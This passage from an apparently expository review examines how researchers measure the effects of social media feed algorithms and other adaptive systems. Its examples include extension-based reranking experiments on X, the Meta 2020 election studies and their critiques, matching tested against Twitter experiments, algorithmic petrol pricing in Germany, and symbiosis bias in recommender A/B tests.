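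*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. *Science* published the study as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

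The researchers ran two parallel trials, each with its own control group. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one trial (727 participants) and inserted extra ones in the other (529 participants). It left feeds unchanged for the first three days, then applied the treatment for seven. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

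| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so neither trial would be convincing alone. They imply a standard error of about one point or slightly more, which means a true effect of two points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Together the trials are much stronger evidence, because if reordering made no difference, chance would produce results at least this strong in both predicted directions about three times in 10,000. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, though its size remains uncertain.

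Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This comparison describes the size of the effect, not how long it lasts, because the final survey took place only a day after the week of treatment ended. In short surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect either difference.

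Participants who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. In this study, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and those who guessed at a change were wrong. The extension never deleted a post. Team member Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News that the researchers were cautious about removing anything because of concerns about censorship.

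### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale, testing five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 participants from September 2024 to February 2025. Three came from a competition among researchers. The organisers chose the other two, which use classifiers built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw also helped fund the study, and some of its staff are co-authors.

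The main measure was an index of affective polarization that combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people felt having friends from each party. The researchers also asked about experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing content that was "bad for the world". The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

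| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
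| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Each polarization figure for a single ranking has a margin of error of about 0.035 either way, so readers cannot tell from the table which ranking works best. The combined effect is tiny, equivalent to moving a person from the middle of a bell curve to the 49th percentile. On average, people felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 points. On its own, that change is significant only at the 10% level.

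Stray and colleagues present the 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 measures only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 is a narrowing of the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and part of it seems to have come from people cooling towards their own side.

The study had ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The combined polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant under the strictest correction for ten tests. It is still reasonable evidence of a small effect, because the researchers registered the outcome and the pooling in advance and all five estimates are in the same direction.

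The rankings also changed the average daily time people spent on each platform, which fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, about a tenth of the time participants spent there in the browser. If X's own algorithm had already been maximizing these users' browsing time, outsiders should not have been able to increase it. The company may have a different goal, or it may be trying to maximize browsing time and doing so imperfectly.

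### The company's algorithm and the alternatives

The experiment with X's setting tested a product that millions of people use. Its result is evidence of how X's algorithm, as the company ran it in 2023, affected users' opinions. It cannot identify which part of the algorithm was responsible, because changing the setting alters several things at once, including which accounts appear, in what order, and how much of the feed is news or entertainment.

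The extension experiments can isolate the effect of one part of a feed, such as hostile posts, but they test rankings that no platform offers. They show that a different feed would have different effects, which is useful to anyone proposing a remedy. However, they do not establish that the existing algorithm made people more hostile, because a chronological feed might contain just as many hostile posts.

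Piccardi and colleagues argue that X's algorithm probably does amplify hostile political posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others and the algorithm favours engagement. In their own data, however, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder ones. This supports the idea that ranking by engagement promotes political posts in general, but not that it favours hostile ones. Gauthier and colleagues compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one and found no detectable effect on affective polarization.

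These findings are compatible, since removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts may be a much bigger change than switching tabs, and the studies took place a year apart. The extension experiments provide some evidence that X could reduce polarization, at least among politically engaged users on computers, but they don't prove that X is responsible for it.

Because companies keep updating their feeds, these results may not hold for later versions. X published part of its ranking code in 2023, but Piccardi and colleagues point out that what users see still depends on machine-learning models the company keeps private. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the code whether an old result still applies.

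### Who takes part and who drops out

In practice, an extension can alter a feed only in a desktop browser. Phone apps have security features that stop outsiders from intercepting their traffic, and app stores do not allow modified versions of them. This restricts who can take part. Of the 4,293 people who began screening through one firm that recruited for Piccardi and colleagues, only 1,753 got the extension running. The others did not, mainly because they were using phones or unsupported browsers. The desktop restriction also dilutes the treatment, because participants can still see the ordinary feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues required only that people do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and their extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms. An experiment that changed so little of what people saw was unlikely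 to produce a large effect.

The X setting avoids this problem because it requires no software. But researchers have to trust participants to use the assigned feed, and can observe it only for those who agree to install an extension.

Dropouts can bias an experiment if the treatment influences who leaves. For example, if an irritating new ranking drives away the angriest partisans, the people who remain will look calmer than the control group even if the ranking calmed nobody. All three teams checked for this.

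| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | Seven weeks | Seven days | Three to five months |
| Dropped out before the final survey | 22% | 24% | 60% |
| Difference in dropout between groups | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The 60% excludes people who left within the first week. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and entered the analysis. The rankings cannot have caused these early departures, because nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks. The early departures make the sample less typical of ordinary users but do not bias the comparison between groups. Later departures could bias it, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

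Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Stray and colleagues checked for this and found that the link between people's characteristics and their chance of answering was the same with and without treatment. Gauthier and colleagues calculated a best and a worst case, and their conclusions held. In this method, if one group keeps more of its members than the other, the researcher removes the surplus from the top of that group's scores, then from the bottom instead, to see how much the result changes. The method assumes that the assignment doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others more likely to stay.

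All three studies also relied on paid volunteers. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans, and excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, which removed about a quarter of those they screened. People who rarely see politics on X would probably have responded less.

### Consent and cost

Each team had approval from a university ethics board, and every participant gave consent. The study of X's feed setting raises the simplest ethical questions, because any user can choose either feed at any time. The trial that added hostile posts to people's feeds needs more justification, since the researchers expected it to make participants feel worse about their opponents. They argued that the posts already existed on X and that the platform constantly manipulates feeds. Neither point fully answers the objection, because the researchers deliberately gave people more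 of something they suspected was harmful. The trial's short duration and participants' freedom to withdraw are better defences.

Consent covers the participant but not the other people in the participant's feed. The extension used by Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, but participants wrote only 1.2 million posts and comments, so people outside the study must have written nearly all the rest. Gauthier and colleagues deleted account names and post text before releasing their data, which protects the people who wrote the posts but also prevents other researchers from reclassifying them.

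Small effects make these studies expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a simple comparison of two groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. That is about 1,100 for an effect of 0.12 but more than 17,000 for an effect of 0.03. Researchers can manage with fewer if they compare people's answers with the same people's earlier answers, as all three teams did where they could.

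Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, mostly to find participants rather than to pay them for surveys. This came to about $43 for each person in the sample and $107 for each final survey. They say they recruited so quickly that they essentially used up the capacity of the American market-research industry for a few weeks. They also had to keep their software working with three platforms for months. One ranking worked on x.com but not on twitter.com for the first two weeks, and another served out-of-date posts for part of January after a program failed.

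It is debatable whether effects this small matter. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could apply a better ranking to all its users indefinitely, including on their phones, and that writers and politicians might then post less divisive material. Their experiment could not measure the effects of such a change because it altered the feeds of only a few thousand scattered people. Changing a whole platform could have an effect several times larger than 0.03 standard deviations, or a smaller one if users tired of the new feed or writers found ways to exploit it.

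## Field experiments run with the company's permission

A platform can change its feed for a random group of users on any device, and it already records what they see. Outsiders can run that kind of experiment only if the company agrees. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a large set of studies around the 2020 US presidential election. Its researchers designed them with 17 outside academics.

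### Who paid, who held the data and who controlled the text

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, reports that Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees. The academics took no money from the company. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and that Meta could not block any result. The teams registered their plans before the data became available, which made it harder to pick out convenient findings.

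In its 2020 US election research partnership with academics, Meta kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they never had individual users' records on their own computers. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor and the project's appointed independent observer, described this arrangement to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Other researchers can now apply to use de-identified data from an archive at the University of Michigan.

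Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it limited which changes to the feed the academics could test. Some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta did not allow this. The experiments therefore mostly removed something, such as the ranking algorithm, reshared posts or the user's whole account.

### The chronological-feed experiment

Some critics of social media want platforms to show the newest posts first instead of ranking them. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, which appeared in *Science*. Around 40,000 people volunteered through invitations in their feeds, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen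 group saw a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, while the rest kept the ranked one.

Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and reacted to fewer posts. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

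The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization. They found no significant difference in polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

In a parallel experiment over the same three months, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw on Facebook. Among 23,377 users, they found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each, so a small sample does not explain why the project found so little.

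Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the first papers as further signs that the platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarization (Clegg, 2023, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*). Wagner told Hendrix that parts of this statement went beyond the evidence, and that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

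### A comparison group that did not see the usual algorithm

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raised a different objection. Guess and colleagues had not reported the 63 emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's ranked feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The dates of most changes are not public, but election day came 40 days into the 91-day experiment. For much of the study, the people with the "normal" feed probably saw a version that Meta had temporarily changed to reduce misinformation.

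Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate Meta dataset of news link views, together with outside ratings of more than a thousand news sources. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this gap. Subtracting 24 from 40.9 would not show how much, because one study counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, while the other counted all posts from accounts that had been reported at least twice. The 24% also comes from a comparison over time, not from random assignment, so a surge in election rumours could have distorted it.

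Later work from the project supports the objection. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024), González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, including Guess, traced about a billion reshared posts and found that the spread of misinformation dropped dramatically when Meta moderated most aggressively. David Lazer told Northeastern Global News that nobody can say which of Meta's measures mattered, but that misinformation was unlikely to collapse by itself just before an election. The academics asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them. But an earlier study that the paper cites found that one measure, promoting credible news sources, had minimal effects.

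Guess and colleagues did acknowledge in the original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not tell from this general caution that the ranking had changed during the experiment. *Science* published an editorial alongside the criticism because its editors wanted the caveat to be more prominent, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

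### An estimate that holds only for its dates

The randomisation remained valid despite the emergency changes. Both groups experienced the same election at the same time, so the difference between them is still a sound estimate of the chronological feed's effect during those three months. It is harder to apply that estimate to other months.

Suppose an experiment runs for equal numbers of ordinary weeks and emergency weeks. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of each feed that comes from untrustworthy sources.

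| | Ordinary weeks | Emergency weeks | Whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Chronological feed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of switching to chronological | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The researchers would correctly report that the chronological feed raised exposure by one percentage point. But if the company uses its emergency settings for only two months in every 24, the average effect over the whole period is

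(22 × (−2) + 2 × 4) / 24 = −1.5 points.

A reader who took the published result as a general fact about the two feeds would get the direction of the difference wrong. Recruiting ten times as many participants would make the misleading figure more precise without correcting it. Analysing the two periods separately would reveal the reversal, but the researchers would need to know when the settings changed.

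Bagchi and colleagues did not show that any such reversal happened on Facebook. Their evidence does not establish whether the usual algorithm shows people more or less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would. It also does not establish whether that algorithm increases polarization, because the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually restrained version of the algorithm.

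They also point out that the academics had to register their plans in advance while Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm, and that a company that knows it is being studied could change its feed to look better. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and the risk of unrest after the election was an obvious reason to change the feed.

### Removing untrustworthy sources

The same problem affects a later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). For about three months around the election, the researchers removed posts from half the participants' feeds if the source had repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% on both platforms, but beliefs and attitudes did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

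Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney puts the sample at nearly 16,000 people and points out that the experiment changed little. On Facebook, it removed about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day. The emergency measures were already in force for everyone, so the experiment tested the effect of extra filtering on a feed that Meta had partly filtered.

The paper also measured exposure across 231 million adult US Facebook accounts. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so unflagged misleading posts counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged content.

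The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing known repeat offenders for three months does little to change people's minds in the short run, but it does not show that misinformation in general is harmless. Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025.

### When everyone else keeps the old feed

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of Facebook's users. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that this makes the experiments unsuitable for measuring effects on society. Someone with a chronological feed still sees what their friends share, and those friends found much of it through the ranking algorithm. This interference makes the difference between users with changed and unchanged feeds smaller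 than the effect of changing everyone's feed.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to testing whether surges in demand cause power cuts. If an experimenter overloads a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and no substation loses power. If the experimenter overloads enough of them to bring down the grid, the untreated substations lose power too. In both cases the treated and untreated substations have the same outcome, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that surges are harmless.

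In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former Facebook economist, takes the effects on affective polarization in three of the experiments to be under 0.03 standard deviations, while American polarization grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. He guesses that social media's effect on the whole country is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. An individual effect of 0.03 would then correspond to a national effect of 0.3 to 0.6, or roughly a quarter to a half of the growth. The multiplier is rough, but a tiny experimental effect does not rule out a large national one. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not seen a similar increase.

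Researchers could reduce interference by assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no social media experiment that has done this. It would be very hard without the platform's help, since the company holds the data on who is connected to whom.

### Independence by permission

Wagner watched more than 500 hours of the project's meetings and interviewed 41 people. In *Science* he called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he concluded that the project should not be a model for others, because it had "independence by permission".

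Wagner found no sign that Meta had altered results. His evidence concerns what the academics could ask for. For one paper, the lead researchers asked Meta for data on which users followed which others, and it refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned the missing data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data after all. Meta had supplied a different kind of network data for another paper. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

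Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers had told Wagner that they expected the experiments on the platforms to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. This also made practical sense because the experiments were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed. As a result, the first headlines mostly suggested that Facebook was not to blame, while slower work on what people saw came later.

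### What the access was worth

With the company's permission, the academics got far better data than outsiders can collect. In the experiment on like-minded sources, 83% of eligible participants completed at least one survey after the election, whereas most participants in the browser-extension study by Stray and colleagues had dropped out by the final survey. Facebook's logs recorded what participants saw each day, in enough detail to reveal a server fault that weakened the treatment on 2 and 3 November. The academics could also change the real ranking instead of rearranging posts after Facebook's system had chosen them.

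The sample was still unusual. For the experiment on reshared posts, Meta advertised to 14.6 million Facebook users and 1.3% agreed to take part. Iyer reports that the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers used weights to correct for such differences, but only those they had measured.

The political scientist Kevin Munger admires the craft of the experiments but doubts that they taught anyone much. *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* points out that researchers normally check whether a finding applies elsewhere by repeating the study, but these experiments can't be repeated. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so the product described had disappeared by the time the comparison was published. Munger had earlier used the term "temporal validity", in *Knowledge Decays* (2019), for whether a finding still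 holds later.

Munger also criticises how the project treated results near the threshold for statistical significance. In one experiment, deactivating Facebook for six weeks before the election lowered people's support for Donald Trump by an estimated 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.6). The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had registered. The correction is a reasonable guard against false positives, but missing the threshold does not show that there was no effect, and the best estimate is large enough to decide a close election.

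Munger (2024) concludes in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that governments should regulate platforms proactively instead of waiting for academics to measure their effects. According to a summary of the paper, Meta reportedly spent $20–25 million on the project, or about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue. That supports the argument that platforms could afford to study themselves much more, but it does not show which rules would work. A regulator choosing between two feed designs would still want experiments like these.

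Some drawbacks of cooperation came from the terms of this agreement and were avoidable. A company could give the academics a dated log of every change to its ranking, even if it kept the details secret until the experiment ended. The academics could then check whether the effect differed before and after each major change. Gauthier and colleagues did not need permission for their experiment on X, but they had no such log either. A company's help is most valuable when it includes information that outsiders cannot reconstruct, such as what Meta withheld about its emergency changes.

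## Causal inference without an experiment, and the problem of systems that adapt

Outsiders often cannot randomise. The feature they want to study may be impossible to turn off, or the change may be over before anyone thinks to measure it. They then have to rely on observational data, meaning records of what people and companies chose to do. In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) accept that such data can provide causal evidence but consider it never quite as convincing as an experiment. How much less convincing it is depends on the assumption behind each method.

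### Three methods and their assumptions

*Matching* compares each user of a feature with non-users who have the same recorded characteristics, such as account age and number of followers. A regression can instead predict what each user would have done without the feature. Weighting gives more influence to the non-users who most resemble users, much as off-policy evaluation reweights logged actions. All these methods assume the researcher has measured everything that influences both the choice to use the feature and the outcome. If lonely people are more likely to turn a feature on and also sleep worse, and nobody recorded loneliness, their worse sleep will look like an effect of the feature, even after matching.

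*Difference-in-differences* compares changes instead of levels. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to study its effect on mental health. Suppose the share of students reporting anxiety rose from 20% to 26% at colleges that gained access, and from 22% to 24% at colleges still without it (the figures are invented). The estimated effect is (26 − 20) − (24 − 22) = 4 percentage points. Permanent differences between the colleges cancel out. The method assumes that, without Facebook, anxiety would have changed by the same amount in both groups. It fails if the site opened first at colleges where anxiety was already rising faster.

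A *natural experiment* uses an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a server outage. The event is an *instrument* if it affects the outcome only by changing exposure. If an outage cuts average use by 30 minutes and people sleep 6 minutes longer, the estimate is 0.2 minutes of sleep lost per minute of use. An outage is a bad instrument if the storm that caused it also kept people awake. The random assignment in the study of X's feed setting was also an instrument, so the researchers could divide the effect of assignment by the change in use.

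### A test of matching on Twitter

Researchers can check an observational method by comparing its estimates with the results of a randomised experiment. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) did this for four features of Twitter (now X), each with data on millions of users. Belli worked at Twitter and the company supported the research, so it was not an outside study.

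In each experiment, Twitter withheld a feature from a control group and switched it on by default for a treatment group, whose members could opt out. Between 1% and 10% of the treatment group opted out. Comparing the two groups gave the true effect. For the observational estimate, Milli and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with those who opted out. An outsider who surveyed users of X's two feeds would make the same kind of comparison.

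They tried a simple difference in averages, exact matching on three characteristics, and regression and weighting on twelve characteristics, including the account's age, followers and privacy settings.

| Feature | Outcome | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong sign |
| Personalised emails | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong sign |
| Algorithmic timeline | Minutes on the timeline | Wrong sign |
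| Filter for low-quality notifications | Blocks of strangers who mention the user | Right sign, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

The experiments found that personalisation increased the time people spent on Twitter, but all four methods found a decrease.

Self-selection can produce this result even when few people opt out. Suppose 95% of users keep the algorithmic timeline and spend 30 minutes a day on it, but would spend 28 on a chronological one. The other 5% are enthusiasts who switch the algorithm off and spend 60 minutes. The observational comparison gives 30 − 60 = −30 minutes. In the experiment, the treatment group averages 31.5 minutes and the control group 29.6. Dividing the difference of 1.9 minutes by the 95% who kept the algorithm gives the correct effect, +2 minutes.

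Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for why people who opted out used Twitter more. They may be heavy users who like to adjust settings, or the minority who enjoy Twitter more without personalisation. The experiments cannot separate the two, because people who opt out do not receive the feature in either group.

The usual check on the weighting did not reveal the error. After weighting, nearly all the measured characteristics differed between the groups by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which researchers generally accept as balanced. The remaining difference must have been in something Twitter had not measured or had measured badly. The researchers also could not match people on how much they used Twitter just before opting out, because those who never opted out had no corresponding date.

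Milli and colleagues see a "Catch-22" in using people's own choices of settings as data. Platforms offer settings because nobody can model what each user wants, but matching works only if the researcher can model why people chose as they did. They accept that this is not a formal contradiction, and they do not apply the criticism to designs such as instrumental variables, which deal with confounding in another way.

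Evidence from four features of one platform cannot establish that matching always fails. Milli and colleagues note that observational studies of medical treatments have sometimes produced results very close to those of randomised trials, while studies of job training and online advertising have done worse. Matching may also be especially hard for settings that only a few per cent of people change, because those people are so unusual. But an outsider would normally have fewer characteristics to match on than Twitter's own researchers had, and no experiment to check the results against.

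### Petrol prices and software that nobody could see

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied 16,027 German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. They had excellent price data because stations must report each price change to a public body within a minute. But they did not know which stations used "algorithmic pricing" software, which sets prices automatically from data on rivals, sales and costs. Trade publications suggested that this software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017.

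The team inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. For each station, it measured the number of price changes a day, their average size and how long the station took to respond to a rival. It then used a statistical test to find the week in which each measure changed most sharply. If at least two of the three changed within four weeks of each other, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations met this criterion, most of them in mid-2017.

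Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected profits, such as having better managers. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that adopted the software as an instrument. If that share was large, the brand's headquarters had probably helped stations to adopt, for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. This approach assumes that headquarters affected a station's margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) only through the software, which would be false if a brand introduced the software along with a new pricing strategy. A second instrument, the quality of local broadband, gave similar but somewhat larger estimates.

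Average margins rose by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%, after stations adopted the software. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no rival in their postcode area. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 3.2 cents, or about 38%, if both did. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without rivals too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

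The estimates changed as the team revised its methods. In an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the version accepted for publication. That version dropped the size of price changes as a sign of adoption and added two others, how strongly prices responded to crude-oil costs and to local weather.

| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all local stations adopted |
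|---|---|---|---|
| Early working paper by Assad and co-authors | – | 9% | 28% |
| Assad and colleagues, 2021 | About 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted version, from Clark and Ershov | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% |

The last column covers areas with two stations in the first two versions, and areas with two or three in the final version. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than any single version suggests, but the main pattern remained. The published article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), again reports higher margins only for stations with rivals and, in small markets, only where every station adopted algorithmic pricing.

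In the 2021 analysis, margins in two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Each station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, with no similar change in its response to price rises. When a rival matches every cut immediately, cutting prices wins few customers, so both stations can keep prices high without any agreement. The delay is consistent with software slowly learning this, but human managers could have learned it too. The records end in December 2018, so they cover only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted the software in mid-2017.

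Nobody outside the software companies knew whether the stations were using RL. This matters because economists had shown in simulations that RL algorithms can learn to keep prices high and punish undercutting. Assad and colleagues found only one detailed description of petrol-pricing software, from the Danish company a2i. It didn't mention trial and error, and the software seemed closer to a system that only learns from past data. A trade magazine had reported that a2i's product was available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never operated there. Clark and Ershov later wrote that many such algorithms "will use reinforcement learning techniques", but offered no evidence about the German stations.

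The study provides good evidence that a change in pricing behaviour, probably caused by software, raised margins where competitors made the same change, but it provides no evidence about RL in particular. The researchers could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which might have coordinated their prices, or different ones. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities conduct a census of the software, which would settle that question and replace the inferred adoption dates with actual ones.

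### When both groups train the same system

Randomisation removes self-selection, but the test groups can still affect each other if the system keeps learning. If a video app gives half its users a new recommendation policy and both policies learn from all users' data, each group's behaviour changes what the other group sees. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

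Suppose the old policy recommends only proven clips, and its users spend 40 minutes a day on the app. The new policy also recommends unknown clips. This reduces its users' time by 2 minutes a day, but it reveals good clips that the app can then recommend to anyone. If every user were on the new policy, these discoveries would add 10 minutes, for a total of 38 + 10 = 48. The true effect of switching the whole app is therefore +8 minutes a day.

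In an ordinary test with half the users on each policy, the app makes half as many discoveries as it would with everyone on the new policy, and it shares them with all users. These discoveries add 5 minutes to everyone's viewing, so users watch for 38 + 5 = 43 minutes under the new policy and 40 + 5 = 45 under the old one. The measured effect is −2 minutes, so the company rejects a policy that would have added 8 minutes if everyone had used it.

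In Brennan and colleagues' model, when each policy's data helps both groups equally, the bias is the value of the old policy's data minus the value of the new policy's data. Here the bias is 0 − 10 = −10, which turns +8 into −2. The table applies their model to two other designs.

| Design | Old policy | New policy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one policy (the truth) | 40 | 48 | +8 |
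| Ordinary test with shared data | 45 | 43 | −2 |
| Each policy learns only from its own users | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Whole groups assigned at random, with 80% of useful data coming from within a user's own group | 41 | 47 | +6 |

Separating the data correctly identifies the direction of the effect but underestimates the benefit, because the new policy learns from only half as many people as it would after a full launch. Assigning groups works better here because most useful data comes from people with similar tastes, who receive the same policy. If less of the useful data came from within each group, separating the data could work better. In the team's simulations, with 100 users and 1,000 items, both designs reduced the bias, and separating the data usually reduced it more. Assigning groups made the results less precise.

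Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this leakage on a large commercial recommender. The company had promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries, which made up 25% of the experiment. Viewing of recent content also rose in the other countries, especially those where tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The team concedes that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof, since similar countries might have changed together anyway.

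Whether sharing data reverses the result depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses this for bandits, the simplest RL problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. Alone, it can abandon a good clip after one unlucky showing and never show it again, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of recommendations. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, that algorithm's data corrects its mistakes, while the exploring algorithm bears the losses from exploration. The greedy algorithm's losses then stop growing, and it appears to be the better one. If the worse algorithm's fault is exploring too much, the test still picks the right winner.

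Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the gradual launches companies already run. In the video example, average viewing across all users is 40.8 minutes with 10% on the new policy, 44 with 50% and 47.2 with 90%. The overall average rises as more people move to the policy that appears to be losing, which indicates that the test result has the wrong sign. A seasonal rise in viewing could produce the same pattern, so to rule this out a company would need to both raise and lower the share of users on the new policy.

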